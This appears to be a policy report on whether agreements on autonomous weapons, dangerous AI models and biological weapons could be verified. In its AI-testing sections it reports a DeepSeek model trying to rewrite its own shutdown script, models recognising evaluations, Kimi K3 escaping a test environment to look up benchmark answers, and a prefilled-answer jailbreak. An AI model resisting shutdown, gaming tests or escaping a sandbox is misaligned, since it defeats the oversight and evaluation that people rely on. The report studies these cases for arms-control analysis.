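### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so one government can block a decision. Before the Review Conference of November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be legally binding.

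The conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meetings. Members gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. They did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted them to conclude by the end of 2026. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity.

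The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and to restrict the rest. Midway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

Support looks broader in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto, but its resolutions are not binding. In December 2023 the Assembly voted 152 to 4, with 11 abstentions, to express concern about autonomous weapons and request a report on them. The United States voted in favour, Russia voted against, and China abstained. By late 2025 the United States had joined Russia in voting against a further resolution, while China again abstained. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.

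A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has produced political commitments. At the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 governments present signed a declaration that affirmed human responsibility for AI-enabled weapons and called for testing, training and clear chains of command. Neither the United States nor China signed.

The countries most willing to accept rules are mostly not the ones with the most advanced military AI. A binding protocol would not solve the problem of checking compliance, because the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) has no inspectorate. Its members would have to create one or rely on each other's reports.

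### A drone before and after a software update

Imagine an army has 1,000 identical drones, each carrying a camera, a radio, a warhead and a small computer. An operator watches the video, chooses a target and presses a button to attack, while the computer keeps the drone steady and follows the target. Technicians then load new software overnight. The computer now compares the camera's images with a library of enemy vehicles and attacks whatever matches, without waiting for the button.

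| Evidence | Under remote control | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Parts | Camera, radio, warhead, computer | The same |
| Demonstration flight | Waits for the operator | Also waits, if the host selects the old mode |
| Radio signals | Video one way, commands the other | May stop, or the host may keep sending them |
| Operators | One for each drone in flight | Fewer needed, but the host may keep them at their desks |
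| Software | The declared version | A different version, until somebody restores the old one |

The software is the only reliable difference between a drone under human control and an autonomous one. It is also what an army would least like to show, because a rival who knew how the drone recognises a tank could paint tanks to fool it.

The inspectors might avoid reading the software by using hashes, short codes that reveal whether data has changed. A laboratory trusted by both sides would examine the approved version and record its hash. Inspectors would then choose drones at random and check that their software produced the same hash. This would verify the software only on the day of the visit, and the army could restore the approved version before the inspectors arrived. If each update took five minutes, 20 technicians could restore all 1,000 drones in a little over four hours. Under the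 Chemical Weapons Convention, even the fastest challenge inspection comes with 12 hours' notice.

Watching the drones in use would not prove whether a person controlled them either. A drone that attacks in radio silence may look autonomous, but in Ukraine both armies steer some drones through long optical fibres, which give off no radio signal. Wreckage can sometimes reveal the software, but not if the explosion destroyed the memory or the owner encrypted it. According to Anews, outsiders often cannot tell how far a person took part in an attack.

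Jamming gives armies a strong reason to switch their drones from remote control to autonomous operation, because a remotely controlled drone is useless once an enemy cuts its link, while an autonomous one can keep working. An army might keep its drones under remote control for years while holding the autonomous software in reserve. It would not have broken a rule that only covers use, but it could do so within hours on the first day of a war.

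### Sealed records of each attack

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed checking the decision to attack instead of the machine. An identifiable person would have to authorise each attack by an uncrewed weapon. The armed force would keep a secret record of what the operator saw, what command the operator gave and when, and would give an international treaty organisation only a hash of that record.

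Suppose a drone then hits a warehouse at 14:05 on 3 March, and the victims say that no person was in control. The organisation asks the accused government for its record of the attack. If the government produces one, inspectors compute its hash and compare it with the hash they received in March. A match shows that nobody wrote or altered the record after the complaint. If the government never deposited a hash for that time, it would have to explain why.

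Critics may object that armed forces would never reveal their operations, but a hash reveals at most that an attack took place. A rival could count the hashes to learn how busy a drone force was, though the owner could hide this by depositing dummy hashes. Dummies would be little help in cheating, because the organisation would still ask for a record that matched a particular strike. Opening the disputed records is more sensitive, and a government might insist on a delay or on neutral inspectors.

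Jamming might also stop a drone from sending its data home, but the operator's station can keep the record instead. If the link was too poor to show the operator a target and carry a command back, the attack was probably not under remote control.

The proposal is weaker against a government that fakes the records from the start. Such a government could let software choose every target while a clerk presses a button that does nothing. A hash proves that a record existed by a certain time, not that it is true. In 2013 a government would have needed actors or doctored film to fake what the operator saw. Now AI can generate convincing video cheaply, possibly within the treaty's deadline for depositing the hash. Cameras could sign their images with a secret key, but the government under suspicion would own the cameras and might have made them.

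Staging human control would still be a burden. If the treaty required a real operator and a working link for each attack, an army that kept both would lose much of the speed and independence that make autonomous weapons attractive. Faking them would require many people to keep the secret for as long as the records might be opened.

A genuine record may also show that the operator barely looked at each attack before approving it. If one operator approved 1,200 attacks in an eight-hour shift, each approval took 24 seconds on average. Inspectors could compare that figure with an agreed minimum, which would be one of the few ways to measure "human control" as a number. The figure would not measure attention, because an operator might think hard for ten seconds or stare blankly for sixty.

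Someone also has to notice an attack before anyone can ask about it. A strike on a city would have many witnesses, but an attack on a submarine or a remote outpost might have none, and the victims may not know whose drone it was. Gubrud and Altmann's scheme would probably work best for a government that wants to prove its innocence, because an honest record from the time of the attack is hard to produce otherwise. It would do little to stop a government that had decided to switch to autonomous weapons at the start of a war.

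### Limits on things inspectors can see

Governments could instead limit features of weapons that do not change with the software.

| Limit | Main evidence | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Number of large armed drones | Satellites, counts at bases and factories | Small drones, which factories build from civilian parts |
| Range | Size, fuel and observed test flights | Modified versions, and long-range drones tested over short distances |
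| Kinds of target | Damage and casualties | Violations until after they happen, and whether they were accidents |
| Places of use | Radar, patrols and wreckage | Drones that enter during a crisis |
| A rule that software must wait for a person | Code and sealed records | Software that technicians replace before a visit |

Arms control agreements have traditionally limited the number of weapons. Such limits could work for drones the size of aircraft but would not work for small ones, because Ukraine alone makes millions a year and a workshop can add explosives to a commercial camera drone. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe put recent drones in their arms control "dead zone".

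A ban on weapons that target people is morally attractive because it would rule out some of the worst uses. Investigators could check for violations by looking for a pattern among the dead and wounded, but a single strike would prove little, because a drone built to attack lorries will also kill their drivers.

A limit on where weapons can be deployed is probably the easiest to check. Two countries could keep all armed drones at least 100 kilometres from a disputed border, whatever their software. China already accepts limits on troops in a zone of that width under its 1997 agreement with Russia and three Central Asian states. An inspector who finds an armed drone inside the zone does not have to work out who or what was going to fire it. A propeller drone flying at 150 kilometres an hour would need 40 minutes to cross the zone, enough time for a telephone call and for air defences to get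 ready.

Each of these limits is easier to check because it applies whether or not a weapon is autonomous, but each also has drawbacks for that reason. The border rule would also keep out remotely controlled drones that the armies may want for defence, and it would permit fully autonomous weapons everywhere else.

A limit on hardware might address the real concern more directly. The SALT II treaty of 1979, which never entered into force, required certain bombers with long-range cruise missiles to look different from those without them, in ways related to their function. Governments could similarly agree that remotely controlled drones must not carry a processor powerful enough to recognise targets, and inspectors would open a random sample to check. If technicians needed an hour to fit or remove a processor, 20 of them would need 50 hours to convert 1,000 drones, compared with about four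 hours for a software update. A challenge inspection at 12 hours' notice could then find most of the processors still in place. Armies would dislike the rule because the same processors help drones to navigate. Chips that can recognise a vehicle are also small and cheap.

The same idea could support the Lima promise. The nuclear powers could agree not to put nuclear weapons on uncrewed aircraft or vessels that go on patrol, since a bomber without a cockpit is easy to recognise. Russia would have to give up Poseidon, its nuclear-armed underwater drone. The rule would not cover missiles in silos, which have no crew and depend entirely on the command system that nobody may inspect.

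## What could governments promise about AI models that help attackers?

A government could promise to require its developers to test models before release, remove dangerous material from the training data, put safeguards on use, protect the weights from theft, and meet certain conditions before publishing weights. These steps are meant to make AI less useful to someone planning a biological or cyber attack. Promises about models are easier to check than promises about weapons, at least for some models, because no government will let a rival into its nuclear command posts, while American officials can already download many Chinese AI models and test them.

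### Which models can an outsider test?

Anyone with enough computing power can test an open-weight model as often as they like, with no company watching, and know that they have the same file as everyone else. But if they find after two months that the model can help make a pathogen, the developer cannot recall the copies.

Most American frontier models run on their developer's computers, and customers only send requests and receive answers. The developer can repair or withdraw such a model, but outsiders see only its filtered behaviour, which can differ greatly from what the model does without filters. In tests by the Beijing organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 12% of cases with the provider's filters on and in 40% without them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A foreign government that tested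 only the filtered service would underestimate what the downloadable version might do.

Outsiders cannot test a model that stays inside a laboratory unless the developer gives them access. A developer can also limit access to a few partners. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Anthropic has kept its Mythos Preview model out of general release and offers it to selected organisations for defensive security work. An agreement that covered only public releases would let a government keep its best hacking model unreleased without breaking any promise.

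Open-weight developers sometimes offer a model as a service before publishing its weights, which gives outsiders time to test it while the release can still be stopped. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, offered its Kimi K3 model as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July the American and British governments' testing institutes published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Governments could require such a gap, for example of 30 days, and anyone could check the dates. The rule would also need to give testers better access, because the way Moonshot hosted K3 limited the institutes to a selection of their tests. It would have to specify who could stop the release if the results were bad.

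### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced an improved model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October and published its weights in early November. During training, the company noticed the model was getting better at hacking. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that this ability came partly from security material in the general training data and partly from security tasks in a later stage of training. Moonshot removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks.

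Moonshot then measured the effect. The model received a program's source code, a short hint and a working copy of the program, and had three attempts at each task to exploit a recently disclosed flaw and run code of its own choosing. The table gives Moonshot's results, as reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

| Model | Tasks solved |
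|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro, trained without the removals | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, another open-weight model | 85.7% |

The removals doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they undid only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the skill needed for hacking seems to be programming skill, which no developer wants to remove.

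Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. By its own measurements, the removals lowered K3.1 Pro's hacking ability from above that of DeepSeek's open model to below it. This principle slows the spread of hacking ability but sets no fixed limit, because each stronger model someone else releases raises the level that Moonshot may match. An agreement on these terms would allow more dangerous models every year.

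A foreign government could test how well the released K3.1 Pro hacks, but it could not confirm that the removals caused the drop, because Moonshot never released the version that scored 90.5%. A treaty could require developers to hand over both versions, but they would then have to train and store the more dangerous one. Inspectors could examine the training data instead, if the two sides could agree on which programming material counts as dangerous. Users who have the weights can also train the missing skills back in.

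### What a test result proves

Seeing a model do something dangerous in a test is fairly strong evidence that it can do it. UK AISI and CAISI had K3 attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models completed it in six or seven. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it a way in. They do not conclude that it could break into a bank, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off an alarm had no consequences.

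Showing that a model lacks an ability is much harder than showing that it has one. If K3's true success rate is 10%, testers who try three times have a 73% chance of seeing only failures, and with ten attempts the chance is still 35%. Results also depend on the choice of test. On 41 tasks involving flaws in Chrome's software, K3 never gained full control of the target, while leading American models did so on an average of 20 tasks. Testers who had run only those tasks might have concluded that K3 posed little threat.

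The testers' skill matters as much as the number of attempts, because the same model could pass one inspector's test and fail another's. In *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026) asked K3.1 Pro directly for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, and it complied 0.3% of the time. When they wrote the opening of the model's answer for it, using the same short text each time, it gave harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests.

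That experiment measured whether K3.1 Pro would help, not whether its biological advice would work. Tests of a model's knowledge provide partial evidence of whether its advice would work. In the Virology Capabilities Test, published in April 2025, OpenAI's o3 correctly answered 43.8% of difficult questions about laboratory work, while expert virologists averaged 22.1%. A high score does not show that a beginner could make a virus with the model's help, because that also takes materials and practical skill. The British and American assessment of K3 covered only hacking, so it is not evidence that the model is safe in biology.

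A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Volkswagen's engineers wrote software that made its diesel cars do this in emissions tests, which American regulators exposed in 2015, but an AI model can learn to recognise tests without anybody intending it. China's national cybersecurity standards committee now lists models that deceive evaluators among the risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, The Indian Express reports. Test scores can also exaggerate a model's ability, as when K3 escaped from a British test environment and looked up a benchmark's answers online.

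Deliberate cheating is easiest with a hosted model, because the company could identify foreign testers' accounts and send their requests to a safer version. A company that has published the model's weights cannot do this, but it could still train the model to behave well on familiar tests. New and secret tests make both kinds of cheating harder.

### What a foreign government could check

| Promise | Possible check | What it would miss |
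|---|---|---|
| Test before release | Published results, and the foreign government's own tests | Models that stay inside a laboratory |
| Remove dangerous material | The released model's scores on attack tasks | What the training data contained, and skills that users add later |
| Safeguards on use | Forbidden requests sent to the service | Tricks the testers don't know, and copies without filters |
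| Protect weights | An audit against a shared standard | Thefts that nobody has noticed |
| Conditions on publishing weights | Whether, when and in what form weights appear online | Private transfers to chosen users |

Protecting weights is the hardest of these to verify, because the foreign government is itself a likely thief. A company that explained its defences to a rival's inspectors would be helping them plan a break-in. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, suggest that countries could develop a common standard while each company kept its own defences secret. They point out that countries already share standards for encryption equipment this way. A third party might then confirm that a laboratory met the standard without seeing the weights. Washington and Beijing would still have to find an auditor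 both trusted, and a theft might go unnoticed because copying weights leaves the original in place.

### China's draft rules on publishing weights

On 16 October 2026 two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, explains that the draft would ban the export of AI that is highly successful at writing and running malicious code, evading defences or copying itself. Developers would need a licence to send a frontier model's weights abroad if the model met any one of three conditions:

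- It has at least two trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights).
- Its training took at least 10^26 operations.
- It ranks in the top ten of a recognised leaderboard.

K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and K3.1 Pro is built on it, so future models of that size would need a licence. Foreign officials could easily check two of the conditions by counting the parameters in a published file and reading a leaderboard. The training figure is harder to establish from outside. A licence would prove only that an official had approved the export. The draft provides for "automatic licences", and Colville considers it an open question whether the scheme will be more than paperwork.

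China's draft export controls on AI models would be national law, and Beijing has not promised any other government that it will adopt them. Companies already have to register model exports, but it is unclear what counts as exporting a model, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The controls would not cover services that foreigners use through a website or app, according to Shivam's *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (2026). This makes some sense, since the company can still monitor and block users. But the controls would not stop China's own agencies from using a model that was too dangerous to export.

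Some Chinese companies have already become more cautious. Alibaba released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the hacking ability of its Hy4 model before release. On 3 December DeepSeek published a policy that requires separate approval to release a model's weights, even if the model has been cleared for its online service. The Chinese government has not decided how cautious to be. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that Xi called for both openness and "controllability" in the same speech.

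Any agreement would have to account for the models that are already public. If the United States and China banned the release of models that are strong at hacking, people could still use K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1-Flash. Developers in other countries could also publish new ones unless their governments joined the ban.

### Who does the testing?

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It tests both American and foreign models, often with the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and publishes some of the results. To test American models, it relies mainly on the developers' cooperation, which can give it better access than an ordinary customer has. In the comparison with K3, the testers ran the American models with their safeguards switched off.

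China has stronger legal powers but has spread the work across more organizations. Companies must register models and have them tested before offering certain AI services to the public. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) explains that the early rules were mainly about controlling information online. The duties apply to companies that serve the public in mainland China, so they may not cover a model that a laboratory uses only internally. Framework 3.0 asks developers to check safety during training, but it is only guidance. Much of the work on catastrophic risks comes from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, neither of which is a regulator. The China AI Safety and Development Association, founded in 2025, is a network of existing institutions and doesn't have a testing role like CAISI's.

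To compare methods, CAISI would therefore need to talk to several Chinese organisations. The regulators could require a company to hand over information, while the researchers may know more about testing whether a model can help someone use pathogens or carry out cyberattacks.

### Sharing tests with a rival

Bessent's plan of 10 November to exchange testing practices went beyond the September agreement, which did not mention testing, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as saying "we also expect" such an exchange. Describing how one tests a model is a much smaller promise than agreeing to test every model. The Straits Times reported that after the Shenzhen summit Bessent spoke instead of "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, and said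 the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead.

Bucknall and colleagues examined which kinds of safety research rivals could share. They considered whether cooperation would push AI forward generally, help the rival catch up, expose secrets or create chances for sabotage. They judged verification methods and written protocols, such as safety frameworks or a common definition of an AI incident, to be less risky than the other areas. They found shared infrastructure and tests of models harder but did not recommend avoiding either. Even verification research is risky, because a partner could hide a back door in a jointly designed device, so they suggested developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws.

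Bessent's phrase "best practices" could cover both safe and risky disclosures. Officials could safely tell each other that they test each model several times, with safeguards on and off. Sharing the actual test tasks is riskier, because a rival's engineers could use a good test of hacking ability to check whether each change makes their model a better hacker, and train it to score higher. Sharing the special instructions testers use to draw out a model's full ability is also risky, because these may improve the model in everyday use. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step", which began as a prompting trick and is now built into some products. If American officials revealed which requests defeat the safeguards on American services, Chinese hackers could try them.

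Trump raised a broader version of this objection in September. He argued against opening up American AI, saying that a country in the lead does not share, according to AP's *China, US agree to establish AI safety channel* (2026).

Sheehan replies that the United States should want even its adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable. If a specific test is too sensitive, the two sides can discuss their general approach. He adds that Chinese researchers may well make the next breakthrough in testing, in which case Americans would gain from the exchange. The United States set a precedent in the early 1960s, when it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. The designs were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

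The reply is convincing for general methods but weaker for detailed tests on pathogens and hacking. Nobody can measure in advance whether a test will make a rival's models 2% more capable or 20%, and the most useful tests for preventing attacks are also the most useful for planning them. Bucknall and colleagues mention early experiments with secure environments that keep test questions private. If both countries trusted such an environment, one could run a secret test on the other's secret model, and both would learn only the result. They would need to limit how often a developer could use it. A single pass or fail before each release would reveal very little, but a laboratory that could submit a hundred versions of a model and see each score could use the scores to make its model better at hacking.

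## Can a ban on biological weapons be verified?

The United States, China and Russia have already promised not to make biological weapons, with or without the help of AI. All three belong to the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972 and has nearly 190 members. The convention still has no inspectors, although governments have spent years negotiating over them.

### What the convention forbids

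Members of the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful justification, or equipment for using them as weapons. An older treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, bans their use in war. The convention does not list banned organisms or set limits on amounts, so it covers organisms that nobody could design in 1972, including any that an AI model helps to design. But the same germ may be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme, because whether a member has broken the convention depends on purpose.

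Negotiators left inspections out of the treaty partly because the Soviet Union refused them and partly because Western governments thought they could manage without them. President Richard Nixon had already given up American biological weapons in 1969, after advisers concluded that they added little for a country with nuclear weapons. A member that suspects another of violating the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the United States, China and Russia each have a veto. Members also agreed to exchange annual reports on their laboratories from 1987, but in most years fewer than half have sent one.

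### What happened at Sverdlovsk

The Soviet Union expanded its biological weapons programme after it signed the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the work took place inside Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation, and the programme as a whole employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

When the United States asked for an explanation of the anthrax outbreak, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Some Western scientists found this plausible, because livestock do catch anthrax. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. A team led by the American biologist Matthew Meselson then interviewed families and mapped where the victims had been on one particular day. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. The team established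 this without entering the laboratory, but it needed access to the city, which it didn't get until 13 years after the outbreak.

Western governments learned the size of the programme mainly from Vladimir Pasechnik, an institute director who defected to Britain in 1989. American and British officials visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991 and saw equipment that was hard to explain, while their hosts denied making weapons. In 1992 the United States, Britain and Russia agreed to more visits to each other's sites. The visits ended in the mid-1990s, before Western officials had entered any of Russia's military biological laboratories.

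### The protocol that failed in 2001

In 1991 the convention's members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was technically possible. The experts examined 21 measures, including satellite surveillance, sampling and interviews. They reported in 1993 that no single measure would be enough but that some combinations could be useful.

Negotiators then worked on a legally binding protocol from 1995 to 2001. Under the final draft, members would have declared their biodefence programmes, their highest-security laboratories and some of their production plants. An international organisation would have visited declared sites chosen at random. Members could also have asked it to investigate a suspicious site or outbreak.

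The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials argued that a country that cheated could easily evade such inspections, because the same equipment can make vaccines and weapons. They also feared that inspectors would learn drug companies' trade secrets and the weaknesses in American defences against germs.

Supporters replied that the visits would have made it risky for a government to use large declared plants as cover, as the Soviet Union had done, even if they weren't designed to catch every cheat. On trade secrets, they pointed to chemical weapons inspections, where a host can cover equipment and negotiate what inspectors see. Some also complained that American negotiators had pushed for weaker visits and then rejected the draft for being weak.

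Two months later The New York Times revealed several secret American biodefence projects. In one, the Pentagon had bought ordinary equipment on the open market and built a small germ plant in Nevada to test whether intelligence agencies would notice. The plant made only harmless microbes. Critics thought the project helped explain why Washington disliked declarations, since a rival could mistake it for a violation. But it also supported the American argument that a weapons programme could be hidden, because the purchases seem to have attracted no attention.

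Iraq provides evidence for both sides. After the Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than the protocol would have offered, but it still took them until 1995 to make Iraq admit that it had produced biological weapons. They succeeded largely by collecting trade records from suppliers. The records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mix in which microbes grow, and Iraq could not account for much of it.

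### Why nobody can count germs like plutonium

IAEA inspectors can check a plutonium store with simple arithmetic. If it held 100 kilograms in January, received 20 and shipped 30, it should hold 90 in December. If they measure only 82, the missing 8 kilograms are about enough for one bomb.

Inspectors can account for plutonium because it does not multiply. With microbes, ten doublings turn one vial's worth into about a thousand, and twenty turn it into about a million. A laboratory could show inspectors one vial in January and the same vial in December, having made and destroyed any amount in between. Somebody could also remove a sample too small for anyone to miss. Inspectors can look for inconsistencies in a laboratory's records, but they have no expected total to check the stock against. In Iraq, accounting for growth medium was a partial substitute, and it helped only because the quantities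 were so large.

A biological weapons programme is also hard to detect from its buildings. Unlike a large cluster of AI chips, a germ laboratory may fit on one floor of a hospital and use about as much electricity as its neighbours. The highest-security laboratories are easier to recognise, but most of them do legitimate research.

### The talks in Geneva and Trump's AI proposal

Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when the convention's members set up a working group to strengthen the treaty. The group decides by consensus. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that by the end of the August session, members had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5% of a draft report. They had also settled most of the wording on what future talks about verification should cover.

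The remaining 6.5% includes some of the hardest questions. The United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification, and Iran and Russia had objected to parts of the draft at earlier sessions. If members reject the document as a whole, they no longer have to stand by the parts they accepted. The group's last session is due to run from 7 to 11 December 2026, before a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August that without agreement the process "risks imploding". Even an agreement would lead first to more talks, because the draft would only create another group to develop verification measures.

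In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the convention by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a surprise after more than two decades of American opposition to verification. Fluegel (2025), of the Carnegie Endowment, treated the announcement as a political opening for the convention.

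Little has followed. The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed* (2026) describes a lunchtime event that American officials held in Geneva that December. Under Secretary of State Thomas DiNanno listed ways AI could help, such as completing the annual reports, flagging worrying research, monitoring supply chains and detecting outbreaks. On verification, he called for "new thinking" but did not mention AI. The United States submitted no working paper on the system, and the CBW Events account of the August 2026 session records no American proposal for such a system.

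### What AI could contribute

The most promising use of software in verification is probably analysing trade. UN inspectors took years to reconstruct Iraq's imports, whereas software could compare millions of customs records and flag purchases that don't fit a buyer's stated business.

AI could also search scientific publications, including for topics on which researchers have suddenly stopped publishing. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped printing papers on nuclear fission, and concluded that the United States was working on a bomb. A language model could look for similar gaps in biology research published in many languages. Other software could monitor satellite images of thousands of sites for new buildings or fences, though the images would not show what people were growing inside.

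After an outbreak, AI could help compare the germ's genes with those of known strains and look for signs of engineering. This may narrow down where the germ came from, but it may not settle the question. Scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about the origin of COVID-19, although laboratories have sequenced millions of samples of the virus. They lack information about the earliest cases and about laboratory work in Wuhan, which better software cannot supply.

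Intent is even harder to verify. Nathan Paxton of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit organisation, writes in *Trump-Xi Summit* that the use of a biological tool reveals almost nothing about the user's purpose. He describes how Anthropic tried to judge whether users of its models were working towards a weapon. It combined technical signs, such as the kind of pathogen, with social ones, such as the user's institution and any attempt to hide a location. In one case the model supplied information because the research was explicitly about weakening a pathogen. An international system would usually have less evidence, because it would not see the conversations.

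### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose 20,000 laboratories worldwide are worth watching, and 4 of them secretly work on weapons. Suppose also that an AI system flags 90% of the weapons laboratories and 1% of the others. It would flag three or four weapons laboratories and about 200 others, so fewer than 2% of its alarms would be correct. At New START's pace of 18 inspections a year, inspectors would need about 11 years to visit every flagged laboratory.

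A second test of the same accuracy would cut the number of innocent laboratories flagged to about two and still flag about three guilty ones, but only if the two tests made unrelated mistakes. Their mistakes would probably be related, because a laboratory that studies dangerous germs to develop vaccines may look suspicious in its purchases, its publications and its building. The 90% accuracy figure is also optimistic, because a government that knows which signs the system uses can try to keep a weapons laboratory out of the data.

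False alarms about biological weapons can do great harm. In February 2003, US Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories, a claim that helped make the case for war. The laboratories did not exist, and American investigators later concluded that two suspicious trailers had almost certainly made hydrogen for weather balloons. A score from an AI model would be a poor basis for such an accusation, because other governments could not easily check it.

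The system could still help officials decide where to look more closely. But the convention gives nobody the right to enter the laboratories on the list, so the system would be most useful alongside the kind of inspections the United States rejected in 2001.

### Amodei's minimum agreement

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a narrower promise in September 2026. He said the United States and China should, at a minimum, agree not to use AI to develop biological weapons (Forlini, 2026, *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*).

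A promise not to use AI to develop biological weapons would add almost nothing legally, since the Biological Weapons Convention already bars the United States and China from developing them with any tool. It would also be harder to verify. Finding a weapons programme would prove a breach of the convention, but to prove a breach of the promise, inspectors would also have to show that the scientists had used AI. Amodei (2026) acknowledges in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that checking whether authoritarian governments comply with AI agreements is a serious challenge.

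Making the promise publicly might still reduce Chinese suspicion a little. Paxton warns that China could take an American pursuit of AI superiority as a sign of interest in biological weapons, even if the United States had no such interest. Amodei told CBS News that even the Chinese do not want AI-assisted bioterrorism, as Cumhuriyet's *Anthropic'in CEO'su Amodei'den yapay zekanın gelişim hızına yönelik itiraf* reported. His remark supports working together against terrorists more than it supports a promise about each government's own laboratories.

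### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

In June 2026 Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Sam Altman of OpenAI called for laws to stop people from using AI to make biological weapons, Semafor reported. Their open letter asked the United States to require companies that make synthetic DNA and RNA to screen their orders. Screening would add a safeguard outside the AI model, at the point where a digital design becomes physical material.

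Researchers routinely order DNA by sending a company a sequence of letters. According to ChinaTalk, the company screens the order by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer is suspicious, then fills, delays or refuses it. Companies with about 80% of the world's capacity to make DNA already screen orders voluntarily, but a malicious buyer needs only one that does not. Buyers can also split an order among several companies or make the DNA themselves on a small laboratory machine. ChinaTalk considers these routes real but limited by cost and by the length of DNA they can produce.

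Another problem is that AI may design a harmful sequence that does not resemble anything in the databases. According to *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026), the US standard was due to switch on 13 October 2026 from screening sequences by what they look like to screening them by what they do. Less than two weeks before that date, the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to apply the standard.

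American rules on DNA screening have changed several times. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010, as *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) recounts. A 2024 framework then required scientists with federal life-science funding to buy only from companies that screen. In May 2025 Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking whether they had done so. The government has since issued a new policy, but NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that it covers only federally funded science.

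A Senate bill from Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, would extend the duty by making the Commerce Department require companies to screen both orders and customers, as Bergeson & Campbell's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* explains. The bill, which has not become law, would apply to any company, American or foreign, that sells to American customers. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) argues that such market rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty. The rules would not reach a Chinese company that sells only in China.

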